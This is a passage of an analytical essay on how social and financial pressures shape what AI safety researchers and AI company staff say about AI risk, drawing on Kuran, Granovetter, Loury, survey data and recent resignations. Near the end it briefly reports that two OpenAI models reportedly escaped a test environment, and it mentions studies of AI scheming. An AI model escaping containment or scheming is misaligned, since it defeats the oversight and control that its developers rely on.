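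The effect of a person's manner is the hardest to separate from the other factors. Mechanize's founders advertised the end of human labour, and Shapiro insulted the people he was arguing with. Sevilla mostly explained himself patiently and at length, and commenters treated him better. But they also thought he had less to answer for, and not being called a traitor would have made it easier for him to stay patient.

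Five rows about four people can't support strong conclusions. Among these cases, a job change that looks like helping a rival predicts hostility best, and the opinion alone predicts it less well. A handful of ordinary departures could overturn that ranking, but the public record lacks them. Newspapers don't cover a researcher who decides that the danger is exaggerated and goes to write software for a hospital, and her friends don't post on a forum to say that they still like her or that they have stopped calling.

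## How social costs turn private doubt into public silence

Someone in AI safety who reads the comments about Barnett can guess what criticism she might face if she took a job like his. She can't learn much about what would happen if she only said she had stopped worrying, because few people have done just that. If she guesses it would go badly, she may keep quiet, and then her colleagues have no example to learn from either.

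The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for stating in public a view other than the one you hold in private because of social pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) uses the idea to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everybody. In September 1977 a CIA study found Iran stable and the Shah's position very secure, but he fled sixteen months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told his associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to put down the unrest. That December his lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Iranians who wanted the Shah gone had hidden it from the government, and so also from one another.

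In Kuran's model, a person deciding which side to support in public weighs two things. One is reputation, the rewards and punishments she gets from other people, which depend on how many of them are on each side. The other is integrity, the discomfort of claiming to want something she doesn't. If $x$ is her private preference and $y$ is the one she states, her satisfaction is

$$V(y \mid x) = R(y) + N(y \mid x)$$

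where $R$ stands for reputation and $N$ for integrity. Kuran leaves out whether her side wins, since one person's statement hardly affects that. As she comes to expect more people to join the opposition, joining it costs her less, so a milder private dislike of the government is enough to make her switch. The Shah's keenest supporters therefore held out longest, some of them at great peril after he had fallen.

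Kuran's model does not require a secret police, since a community can also reward one opinion over another with friendship, invitations and grants, though much more gently. But Kuran assumes that people who take an independent position get no reputational reward, which he calls an extreme simplification. That assumption fits AI safety badly, because a member of that community can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still be quite respectable. A doubter there seldom has to lie and can instead stay quiet when the subject comes up at lunch.

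### How one speaker makes room for the next

Whether a doubter speaks can depend on how many others already have. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 30 privately doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. Each doubter would gain something by saying so, perhaps relief or a chance of changing her colleagues' minds. These gains are scored from 1 to 10, with three doubters at each whole number. Speaking also has a cost, measured on the same scale, such as cooler friendships or more difficulty getting the next grant. A doubter speaks if her gain exceeds the cost.

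If speaking costs 8 whatever others do, the six people with gains of 9 and 10 speak, and the other 24 say nothing. A newcomer judging by what she heard would think 6% of the group has doubts, when 30% do.

The social cost of speaking probably falls as more people speak, because each critic has more company. If the cost starts at 9 and falls by 1 for every three speakers, the three people with a gain of 10 speak first, which lowers it to 8. The three with a gain of 9 then speak, which lowers it to 7. After ten rounds, all 30 doubters have spoken.

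If the cost starts at 10, nobody speaks, since a gain of 10 doesn't exceed a cost of 10. The two groups have the same beliefs, but an outsider would think one was full of doubt and the other unanimous.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defines a person's "threshold" as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. In his best-known example, a crowd of 100 people has one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, and so on until everyone is rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter.

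The invented group is just as fragile, because what it appears to believe may depend on whether three people speak. If the cost starts at 9 but the three boldest doubters have already left for other jobs, the largest remaining gain is 9, which isn't enough, so the other 27 stay silent. Now suppose the cost starts at 10, but three of the most timid doubters have accepted jobs elsewhere and no longer care what their colleagues think. If they speak before they leave, the cost drops to 9 and everyone else follows.

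Kuran draws the same kind of picture with smooth curves. In one of his examples, public opposition is stable at both zero and 80%, and moves from zero to 80% only if people expect more than half the population to join. In another, everyone joins if people expect just over 20% to do so. In a third, no expectation could start a revolution, because too few people privately want one. He also shows that private opinion can shift a long way with no visible effect. Even if a fifth of the population wants complete change, everyone may still support the government in public. If this holds in AI safety, evidence that persuades many members that the danger is smaller may at first barely change what they say.

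The theory is easier to apply than to test. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran extended it to Eastern Europe, arguing that people who hid their dislike of communism had misled everyone, themselves included, about how easily it could fall. Macy and Evtushenko, two sociologists who revisited threshold models, note that related models have informed studies of audience booing, crime sprees and failed share offerings. Hidden discontent can usually be seen once people express it, but before that, a group with 30 silent doubters looks the same as a group with none. We therefore can't infer much about how many people in AI safety have doubts from how few voice them.

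Members know about threshold models. *Power Lies Trembling*, a LessWrong review of three books, explains them at length and calls them extremely insightful. But knowing about them may not make anyone readier to speak, since it doesn't change the social consequences of speaking.

### What listeners infer from a doubt

Voicing a doubt can hurt someone's standing even in the AI safety community, which values argument. The economist Glenn Loury, in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), gives a reason that doesn't require anyone to be intolerant. People who hear an unwelcome opinion wonder what sort of person would express it, which is sensible because a speaker who doesn't share their aims may be trying to manipulate them.

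His argument has two premises. The members most loyal to a group's values generally care most about staying in good standing, and the group is known to shun people who offend those values. Anyone who says the offensive thing is therefore probably less loyal than average, since a loyal member would have had more to lose. Loyal members with doubts can see that others will draw this conclusion, so they keep quiet. That leaves mostly disloyal people speaking, which makes the conclusion more accurate.

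A numerical example makes the last step clearer. Suppose 40 people in AI safety think a famous forecast is badly argued. Thirty are still loyal to the cause and as worried about AI as ever, while ten no longer care about it. At first, 15 of the loyal critics and eight of the others say what they think, so a listener who assumes that any critic who speaks is disloyal will be right 35% of the time (8 out of 23). Some listeners then become a little cold towards critics, and only six of the loyal ones keep speaking. If the eight others also keep speaking, the assumption is now right 57% of the time. When only two loyal critics still speak, it is right 80% of the time, although neither anyone's loyalty nor the quality of the forecast has changed.

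Loury's main example comes from the 1980s, when American students demanded that universities sell their shares in companies doing business in South Africa. Some liberal college presidents doubted that this would help. Loury thinks the ones who cared most about fighting racism also cared most about what the students thought of them, so they gave in early. The presidents who held out were increasingly people with little record of supporting progressive causes, and by the end, opposing the policy really was a sign of weak commitment. This is a plausible reconstruction, but Loury didn't count how many presidents followed this pattern, and he names several well-known liberals who opposed the policy openly.

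He describes a similar pattern in the hunt for communists in the early Cold War. Anti-communists who cared about civil liberties had reason to keep quiet, because people might take them for communist sympathisers. As more of them kept quiet, sympathisers made up a larger share of those who still protested, which made it easier for Senator Joseph McCarthy to treat any protest as evidence of communist sympathy.

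A doubter can't avoid suspicion just by announcing that she is loyal. If she begins with "I'm as worried about AI as anyone, but", her listeners may distrust it as they would "some of my best friends are". A record that people already trust works better. Loury points out that Richard Nixon could change American policy towards communist China because nobody could suspect him of being soft on communism. A researcher who has spent ten years predicting catastrophe can probably call a forecast sloppy without anyone questioning her motives, but someone who finished a training programme last summer has no such record.

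Even a good record can fail to protect a speaker. In 1988 Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament and a lifelong opponent of Nazism, gave a speech for the fiftieth anniversary of the Kristallnacht pogrom. He described, frankly and in their own terms, why so many Germans had admired Hitler. Nobody accused him of antisemitism, but he had to resign. Loury admits that the case doesn't quite fit his theory, since the audience knew what Jenninger believed. He suggests that some people may have wanted to punish Jenninger anyway, so that real neo-Nazis couldn't talk the same way. Similarly, a safety researcher's friends may be sure that she means well and still wish she had kept her doubts to herself, because a lobbyist for an AI company could quote her.

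Both of Loury's premises hold less reliably in AI safety than in his examples. The most committed people there aren't always the most eager to be liked, as Elmore's many quarrels show. The community also rewards some kinds of criticism, and in 2022 effective altruists held a contest for criticism of their own movement. Helen Toner agrees that the movement is good at praising long, careful, step-by-step objections, but she worries more about half-formed unease, which newcomers often learn to ignore because the people around them seem to have everything worked out. Leftism virtue cafe, a pseudonymous member of the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same gap in a short post that appeared alongside *Project Idea*. Officially, the user writes, members should think independently, but the message they pick up is that "you should think what we think".

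In Toner's one example that directly concerns AI, a forum poster was reluctant to say in her post that she thought AI might be less important than most members believed. Loury's theory predicts this kind of silence. But this is a single case, and we know about it only because she admitted it afterwards, so the social cost can't have been very high.

Members sometimes infer disloyalty from things that aren't opinions. In a 2018 discussion on the same forum, a woman wrote that after she had a baby, people who had known her for years assumed she no longer cared about doing good on a large scale. Nobody assumed this about the child's father, who was also an effective altruist. Because members often pass on news of jobs and projects informally, she wondered how many opportunities she had missed. If her guess is right, people stopped telling her about work because they thought she had lost interest,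 and could then take her absence as proof.

### Two reports against nine

Silence also distorts what members learn from one another's changes of mind. People in AI safety like to announce when they have "updated", meaning that new evidence has changed their estimate of the danger. Suppose that over a year ten members become less worried and ten become more worried, but each of the less worried members says so with probability 0.2 and each of the more worried with probability 0.9. On average, the public record will show two updates towards doubt and nine towards concern.

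A reader who takes the record at face value will conclude that 82% of the people who changed their minds became more worried. If he knows the two probabilities, he can correct the figures by dividing each count by the chance of a report:

$$\frac{2}{0.2} = 10 \qquad \frac{9}{0.9} = 10$$

In practice he won't know these probabilities, and the answer depends heavily on the smaller one, the chance that a new doubter speaks. If it is 0.1, two reports represent 20 people, and if it is 0.4, they represent five. The same eleven posts could therefore fit a community that is becoming less worried or one that is becoming more worried. There is also about an 11% chance that none of the ten new doubters says anything ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$), and no correction can recover their number from a count of zero.

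Silence alone may be poor evidence of private doubt. Of the people who changed their minds and said nothing, eight moved towards doubt and one towards concern. But if the other 80 members of the group didn't change their minds, only eight of the 89 silent people are new doubters, so someone who suspected every quiet colleague of hidden doubt would be wrong about nine times in ten.

The gap between 0.2 and 0.9 needn't come from fear. Someone newly convinced that AI may kill everyone has an urgent reason to tell people, while someone newly convinced that it won't may find the subject less interesting and go back to other work. A community that never punished doubt could therefore still hear much more about new worries than about lost ones.

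Whatever its cause, the gap matters more in a community whose members treat one another's opinions as evidence. A researcher who has begun to doubt the risk sees nine colleagues become more concerned and two become less so, and may reasonably conclude that she has missed something. If she then gives up her doubt, the lopsided record has changed her private belief.

### Who remains when doubters go

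The example so far has assumed that doubters stay in the group. With the cost of speaking still fixed at 8, six of the 100 members voice their doubts and 24 doubt silently. If 12 of the silent doubters leave, 18 of the remaining 88 members are doubters, so doubt falls by a third, from 30% to 20%. But the six who speak now make up 7% of the group instead of 6%, so an outsider listening to the group would think doubt had risen slightly.

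To see how this affects the group's average opinion, suppose each of the 70 believers puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and each of the 30 doubters puts it at 2%.

| Who leaves | Members left | Share who doubt | Doubters who speak | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 30% | 6 | 14.6% |
| 12 silent doubters | 88 | 20% | 6 | 16.3% |
| The 6 outspoken doubters | 94 | 26% | 0 | 15.4% |
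| All 30 doubters | 70 | 0% | 0 | 20% |

The average level of worry rises with each departure, although nobody has become more worried. Losing the six outspoken doubters raises it least of the three departures but does the most to mislead the people who remain, because a quarter of them still have doubts but don't voice them.

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky called this effect "evaporative cooling" in an essay about how groups react to bad news. Physicists can cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Yudkowsky thought something similar happens when a group suffers a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal about its founder. The most skeptical members leave first, so the remaining members are more fervent on average.

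He was offering an alternative to an explanation by the psychologist Leon Festinger. In 1954 Festinger and his colleagues sent observers into a small American group whose leader, Dorothy Martin, expected a great flood on 21 December and a flying saucer to rescue the faithful. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* reported that when neither came, the core believers became keener to win converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Someone who has given up her job for a prophecy finds it painful to admit that it was false, and new converts help reassure her that it was true.

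That account is now in doubt. In 2025 the researcher Thomas Kelly, working from newly unsealed archives, argued that Martin had recanted and that her group had soon dissolved. Yudkowsky's explanation doesn't depend on this episode, because it rests partly on the arithmetic fact that when the people with the lowest estimates leave a group, the average estimate among those who remain goes up.

The rest of Yudkowsky's explanation does need evidence, because it makes claims about how people influence one another. He thought that undecided members would become more extreme after the moderates left, because they would hear arguments from only one side. He also warned that once the oddest member leaves, somebody else becomes the oddest, which could drive out a series of people who had each seemed quite moderate the year before. His examples, such as the split among the novelist Ayn Rand's followers,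 illustrate these claims but don't test them. Doubters don't always leave promptly, either, as with the nurse who took 18 years to leave the Jehovah's Witnesses.

New people also keep joining AI safety, and enough of them can outweigh the effect of a few departures. But newcomers could add to that effect, since people who think the danger is exaggerated are unlikely to apply.

### Why people who leave rarely explain

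Departures distort a group's opinion more when people don't explain why they are leaving. Toner argues that in effective altruism the people with the most useful criticisms are the least likely to offer them. After years in the movement they know its faults in detail, but by the time they have worked out what is wrong, they have usually also lost faith that it can correct itself. They then have little desire to write a long, careful post for people who probably won't listen, so they quietly drift away.

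*Project Idea* gives further reasons why people who leave the movement may not criticize it publicly. A member who writes a criticism may hope to improve the movement or make a name in it, and perhaps get a job. Someone who is leaving has little use for these things. She may also have trouble explaining herself to people who think in the movement's terms. In Leftism virtue cafe's caricature, a man who says he dislikes the power structure is asked for subjective probabilities and offered a meal-replacement drink. And for someone whose friends, ambitions and even diet came from the movement, building a new life may matter more than listing the faults of the old one. The post proposed interviewing people who had left, as a company might interview former customers. The author had heard members discuss the idea a couple of years earlier but didn't know of anyone who had carried it out.

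Neither writer shows that people who leave have better criticisms than people who stay. Toner was thinking of friends she admires, and she agrees with many of their complaints, so she might well overrate them. A critic who stays also has some advantages, since she knows about recent changes and has to defend her claims to colleagues. But Toner doesn't need the criticisms of people who leave to be better. If they are merely different, the movement still loses something when those people stay silent.

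People who leave because they no longer fear AI have another reason to keep quiet, because they see no emergency. A researcher who believes her old colleagues are making extinction more likely will feel she has to warn somebody, but one who believes they are only wasting their time can let them carry on.

A reader who has seen only the Mechanize founders' essay and the bitter farewell on the forum could easily think that everyone who leaves has a commercial motive or is angry.

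### Staying in silence or going

Making a group hard to leave keeps doubters in it but doesn't make them speak up. If the invented group were very hard to leave, it would keep all 30 doubters and hear from six. If it were easy to leave, it might lose 12 of the silent doubters and would hear from the same six.

Silent doubters still have some influence. One may ask an awkward question in a hiring meeting, quietly decline to sign an open letter, or tell a friend in private what she thinks. A group loses that influence when she leaves, though it also stops paying someone who no longer believes in its work. Donors who give to prevent a catastrophe might reasonably prefer that she leave.

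People who voice doubts risk losing much of what they would lose by leaving the group, so an engineer with a good job offer from a hospital risks less by doing either. Hirschman expected people to complain less when they can easily leave, but being able to leave also makes it safer to complain first. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the engineer still cares what happens to the group.

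The difficulty of leaving the movement may also stop doubts from forming. A friend who read Toner's essay before she posted it suggested that people who go too deep in the early, enthusiastic phase will refuse to ask themselves questions that might lead to doubt. Toner thinks someone whose whole support network is inside the movement will find it harder to think clearly about its ideas, even if nobody threatens them.

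Kuran's model leaves this out because it takes people's private preferences as given, and Loury's doubters also know what they believe. If Toner and her friend are right, a community's opinion could be biased even if its members hid very little doubt. An anonymous survey wouldn't reveal the bias, because the members had sincerely avoided the questions that might have changed their minds.

Toner's friend added that when such a person finally begins to doubt, the experience can be so destabilising that they go straight from devotion to contempt. That could help explain why both of them felt that too few people defend the middle position, that the movement has good ideas and also serious faults.

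### How many people left

Effective altruists have tried to measure how many people leave their movement, usually under the name "value drift", a gradual loss of altruistic motivation. Their best-known estimates date from 2018 to 2020, before FTX collapsed and before chatbots made AI risk a mainstream subject. The movement was smaller then and worked on a much wider range of causes, so the estimates are now mainly of historical interest.

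In 2018 one member counted 38 people he had met during his first year in the movement and kept in touch with. Sixteen had treated altruism as roughly their top priority, and nine of them still did after five years. The other 22 had treated it as one consideration among several, and eight of them were still as involved as before. These figures alarmed many readers. But when asked about the seven who had drifted from the first group, he estimated that most were still giving or working at the second group's level, and that only about two had dropped out completely.

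Two years later an 80,000 Hours staff member collected several estimates. He counted people as dropouts if they had stopped both engaging with the community and doing work it considers valuable.

| Group | Period | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| 17 early staff and volunteers at the Centre for Effective Altruism | 9 years | 3 |
| 24 speakers at a 2014 retreat | 6 years | 1 |
| The other 45 people at the retreat | 6 years | About 9 |
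| About 1,500 people who took the 2014 EA Survey | 4 years | About 40% |

The last figure is rough. 885 people in the 2018 survey said they had joined by 2014, and he assumed that everyone missing had left, although some had probably just not filled in the form. Overall, he guessed that about 10% of the most engaged and socially connected members would leave over five years, compared with about 40% of people who had pledged to donate but were otherwise hardly involved. He didn't consider these numbers especially robust. He also warned, two years before FTX collapsed, that the movement had not yet been through a major public scandal, which might drive more people out.

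These studies did not measure whether people abandoned concern about AI risk. The member who counted his acquaintances deliberately ignored changes of cause. Someone who switched from giving 10% of her income to MIRI to buying malaria nets did not count as having drifted, even if she had stopped worrying about AI. A friend who was still worried about AI but cut her donations sharply when she had children did count.

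The low rates among the most connected people are also hard to interpret, because those people may have believed most firmly or had the most to lose. One researcher who had interviewed members for another project said that some had joined mainly because their friends had, while others had been drawn to the ideas from the start. His impression was that those who had followed friends more often held senior jobs in the movement's organisations, while the others tended to work on their own. If he was right, belief alone is unlikely to explain why so few of the speakers at that retreat had left six years later.

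The 2019 EA Survey asked why people go. Of 1,553 respondents, 27% knew someone who had once been engaged and no longer was. Among those who knew more than ten members well enough to ask a favour, the figure was 72%. So people at the centre of the movement usually had seen somebody leave. Asked for the reasons, respondents could choose as many as they liked:

- 31% chose a lack of interest in the ideas.
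- 30% chose bad experiences with other effective altruists.
- 28% chose a lack of practical opportunities to act on the ideas.
- 25% chose a lack of friends or a local community interested in them.
- 21% chose a change in the person's circumstances.

These answers are second-hand, and the survey asked about people respondents considered a good fit for the movement, which probably left out many who had rejected its ideas outright. Respondents were also much more likely to say they didn't know why someone had left if that person had been highly engaged. This fits Toner's picture of committed people who fade out without explaining why, and is the closest thing to a measurement of it. The survey didn't ask whether anyone had stopped worrying about AI.

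It also asked people who were still involved why their interest had fallen over the past year. The most common reason was being busy, at 18%. Another 12% mentioned a mismatch between the causes they cared about and those the movement favoured, and some were frustrated that one cause had come to dominate.

The following year's survey shows how hard it is to detect evaporative cooling from outside. Rethink Priorities' *Engagement*, a chapter on its results, reports that 38% of the least engaged members ranked a long-term cause, such as risks from AI, pandemics or nuclear war, as their highest priority, compared with 58% of the two most engaged groups. People may come to care more about these causes as they get more involved, or those who don't care about them may leave before becoming very involved. Telling these apart requires tracking the same people from year to year. But few respondents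 gave an email address that allowed this, and Rethink Priorities could track the average person through only 1.3 surveys.

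## Pressures that run the other way

The losses described so far fall on people who stop worrying about AI. But dropping the concern can also pay, sometimes very well, and people who act on their concern can lose money, reputation and the freedom to speak. A safety researcher who privately doubts the danger and an AI company employee who privately fears it may both have good reasons to keep quiet.

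### Pay and shares

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, or in options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price set in advance. Employees earn the right to keep them by staying, which is called vesting, and anyone who leaves early gives up whatever has not yet vested.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined holdings of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. Early hires hold far more than recent ones. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) counts at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* gives a higher estimate of nearly 600, from Hill.com, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Hill.com also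 estimates that 96% of the staff hold more than $1 million.

These are model-based estimates that Reuters could not verify, according to its report in The Business Times, *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Anthropic's filing has firmer figures. On 30 September, its option holders had $119 billion in paper gains, of which about $73 billion had vested. They would get the other $46 billion only if they stayed at the company.

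Leaving Anthropic can mean a far larger loss than anything an AI safety group could impose. Options that Anthropic granted up to 2023 let holders buy shares for an average of 52 cents each, and the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. Somebody with 10,000 such options still unvested would lose nearly $1 million by leaving. Hill.com's chief executive says in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* that very few employees have left, and that they understand what they would give up. However, his business depends on interest in such shares, and employees may also stay because they like the work.

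Going public makes it easier for some employees to leave. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell up to another 35% after the company's 2026 results. Someone who has sold a few million dollars of shares can risk displeasing her employer.

The money comes with the job and doesn't depend directly on what an employee believes about AI risk. Anthropic's leaders say in public that AI could be catastrophic, and its safety researchers hold shares too. A worried engineer at a non-profit can therefore become rich by moving there without changing her mind about the danger. She could lose the money if she decided that the company shouldn't be building the technology at all. It would be much more comfortable for her to believe that AI is dangerous but safer in the hands of careful people. That may be true, but she would have trouble judging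 it impartially.

Even the wish to give money away can give an employee a reason to stay. Mint reports that employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and that Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged. An early employee with $4 million of vested shares could pledge $2 million and have $8 million go to a cause she cares about. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity. If much of this money goes to AI safety, some non-profits may find it harder to criticise the company that made their donors rich.

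### Businesses that need optimists

After Mechanize launched, one commenter worried that optimists about AI can easily find business opportunities that depend on them staying optimistic. The commenter accepted that the optimists might be entirely honest, but thought optimism paid better and that this could distort people's beliefs.

Money could favor optimism about AI by making that opinion harder to give up. A founder who owns a fifth of a start-up worth $50 million stands to lose $10 million if she decides that its product is dangerous and shuts it down. Money could also make optimists more prominent without changing anyone's opinion. If ten researchers disagree about AI, the ones who want faster automation will be the ones who start automation companies, find investors and promote their companies on podcasts, so the public will hear more from optimists.

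Pessimists can't easily profit in the same way. Someone who expects rapid progress followed by a catastrophe can buy AI shares to bet on the progress, but no investment pays out to its owner after the catastrophe.

Barnett had argued against slowing AI for years before he had a company, so the company can't have given him that opinion, though it may now make the opinion harder to drop. Another critic, who suspected that money had influenced the founders, admitted they had no way of knowing. Worry also pays some people. A safety non-profit pays its staff to work on a danger they believe in, and Anthropic's employees became rich under leaders who warn about it. The commenter's point works better as the narrower claim that the belief that AI should be built pays best, and people can hold that belief whether or not they are worried.

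### OpenAI's exit terms

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which people normally keep when they leave a company.

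Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and press reports later valued it at around $1.7 million. After the Vox report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

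Kokotajlo had been willing to lose the money, but the new policy let him keep it. He later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, so he kept both his career and his audience after leaving. The threat may still have worked on other people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many former employees signed and then kept quiet, because those who signed also agreed not to reveal that they had.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

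Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, spent about three years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself.

Coxon says in Mills (2026, *Scoop*) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had usually worked for years, and presumably kept their shares. The value of what Coxon gave up isn't public. But more than four-fifths of Anthropic's staff had joined since the end of 2024, so Hill.com's estimate that 96% hold over $1 million must include many recent hires. A newcomer with a typical grant could probably have expected a seven-figure sum by staying.

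He also gave up less than he might have, because he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he was afraid competition would make it do so later.

Many people in AI safety supported Coxon. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he made the decision alone, then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly spread his statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon while still working there. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

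This welcome was warmer than the experiments on defectors would suggest, since participants in them were cool even towards people who joined their side. But Coxon wasn't quite a stranger. He had spent time among rationalists in London, and many safety researchers have friends at the companies he left.

His timing also helped him get heard. His post had more than 100 million views within days, while Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a similar warning, got about one million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to growing public anger about data centres. He also cites work by Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it, whether or not it is true. The next person to resign over safety may therefore get a response more like Sharma's.

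The hostile reaction came mostly from outside the AI safety community. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called the resignation "an op" that would help Anthropic by bringing in regulations to crush its competitors. Its evidence included reposts within 15 minutes by officers of non-profits that share a major donor, Jaan Tallinn, who has also invested in Anthropic. But AI safety has few large donors, so almost any three of its non-profits might share one. Althouse's *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (2026) quotes the Washington Post, which wrote that critics on the right had accused him, "with little evidence", of being a plant.

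The evidence that Coxon had help with publicity is somewhat better. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* describes a Pirate Wires report that a communications firm tried to book him for an interview the day after he resigned. He had answered "Not at all" when a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with third parties. Neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires. If the report is right, it casts doubt on his answer, but it doesn't show that anybody else persuaded him to resign or that his warning is wrong.

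Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers the probability of extinction too low to be worth discussing, but he thinks Coxon is sincere and objects to people attacking Coxon over personal details and the age of his X account. Lambert suspects Coxon told advocacy groups his plans in advance and asked them to spread the post, and sees nothing unusual in that. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting attacks on former employees who warn about AI, but accepts that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings.

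In November, social media users mocked Coxon for his explanation of why he still held OpenAI shares. At Stanford, the political scientist Rob Reich had asked him why he kept them if he thought the company was endangering everyone. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon agreed they were "blood money" but said he liked money. He said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. A few days after the mockery, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations. The mockery may therefore have cost him more than resigning did, depending on how many shares he has, which he hasn't disclosed. People who share his fears but stay at their companies and say nothing are rarely asked why they keep their shares.

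Barnett's critics said he had taken safety funding and then worked against its purpose, and Coxon's said he was still profiting from a company he condemned. Anyone who is paid by one side and then joins the other seems open to this kind of complaint.

Leaving didn't free Coxon to say everything he knows, either. On 13 November he wrote that a chart in Anthropic's presentation to investors had been a big factor in his decision to leave. It showed a drop in the computing power the company needs to train a model of a given quality, but the vertical axis had no numbers. One researcher at MIT called the chart empty of content. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026), Coxon said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but would not break his confidentiality agreement. So he couldn't answer the criticism, and outsiders can't check his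 interpretation.

By the day Anthropic went public, he was planning to work for a non-profit. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that the media attention had taken a toll on him, though he said he felt fine and was more scared about the state of the world. He had told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might return to an AI company.

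### Speaking up without leaving

Employees have other ways to object. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published a letter asking the companies to let staff voice concerns about risk without retaliation. The four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. They signed after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment, which made the danger easier to point to than in 2024.

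The contrast is good evidence that voicing concern inside an AI company has become easier, but weaker evidence that employees can safely criticise their employers. The 2024 letter complained about the companies, while the 2026 one asked for something from the government, and a junior engineer takes little risk by signing a letter that her bosses have signed. The signatories were also a minority, and would have been only about a fifth of Anthropic's staff even if all of them had worked there.

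Published research may also be treated differently from public statements. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee said policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, so people avoided projects they might not be able to publish. These accounts are anonymous and older than the letter, but the letter doesn't show that the reviews have changed.

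Coxon himself thinks that AI companies talk about slowing down mainly to appease their employees and keep them from quitting en masse. If so, the employees have some power, because they are hard to replace and could easily find other work. In Hirschman's terms, the option of exit would be strengthening their voice.

Pressure inside an AI company may sometimes favour people who worry about AI risk. Lambert writes that he and his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic find that people there, especially at Anthropic, work with "a religious energy". This is a critic's impression, but at a company whose leaders warn about catastrophe, an engineer who finds the warnings silly may keep this to herself, as she might at a safety non-profit.

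### From fringe to fashionable

Worrying about AI catastrophe used to hurt a university researcher's reputation. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". A few established figures took it up anyway, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a research centre at Berkeley. Graduate students without their reputations took a bigger risk in doing so.

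Some of the suspicion toward people worried about AI risk was about whom they associated with. Krueger wrote in 2023 that unsupported claims on LessWrong led some established researchers to think its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but are very confident. Safety researchers also chose to keep their distance from mainstream machine learning. When Krueger asked why they didn't publish in the field's usual venues, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

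The incentives have partly reversed. Safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, according to the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra. Many safety funders favour mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, and in 2024 Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why academics were taking it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

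But academics can work on safety without believing that AI threatens human extinction, and skepticism about that threat remains respectable. One team of researchers has compared studies of scheming by AI models to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see, though the team said it took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence. Lambert thinks Coxon's fame has made such middle positions harder to hold, because more people who want faster AI will now dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers". If he is right, stigma from outside persists but has become more political.

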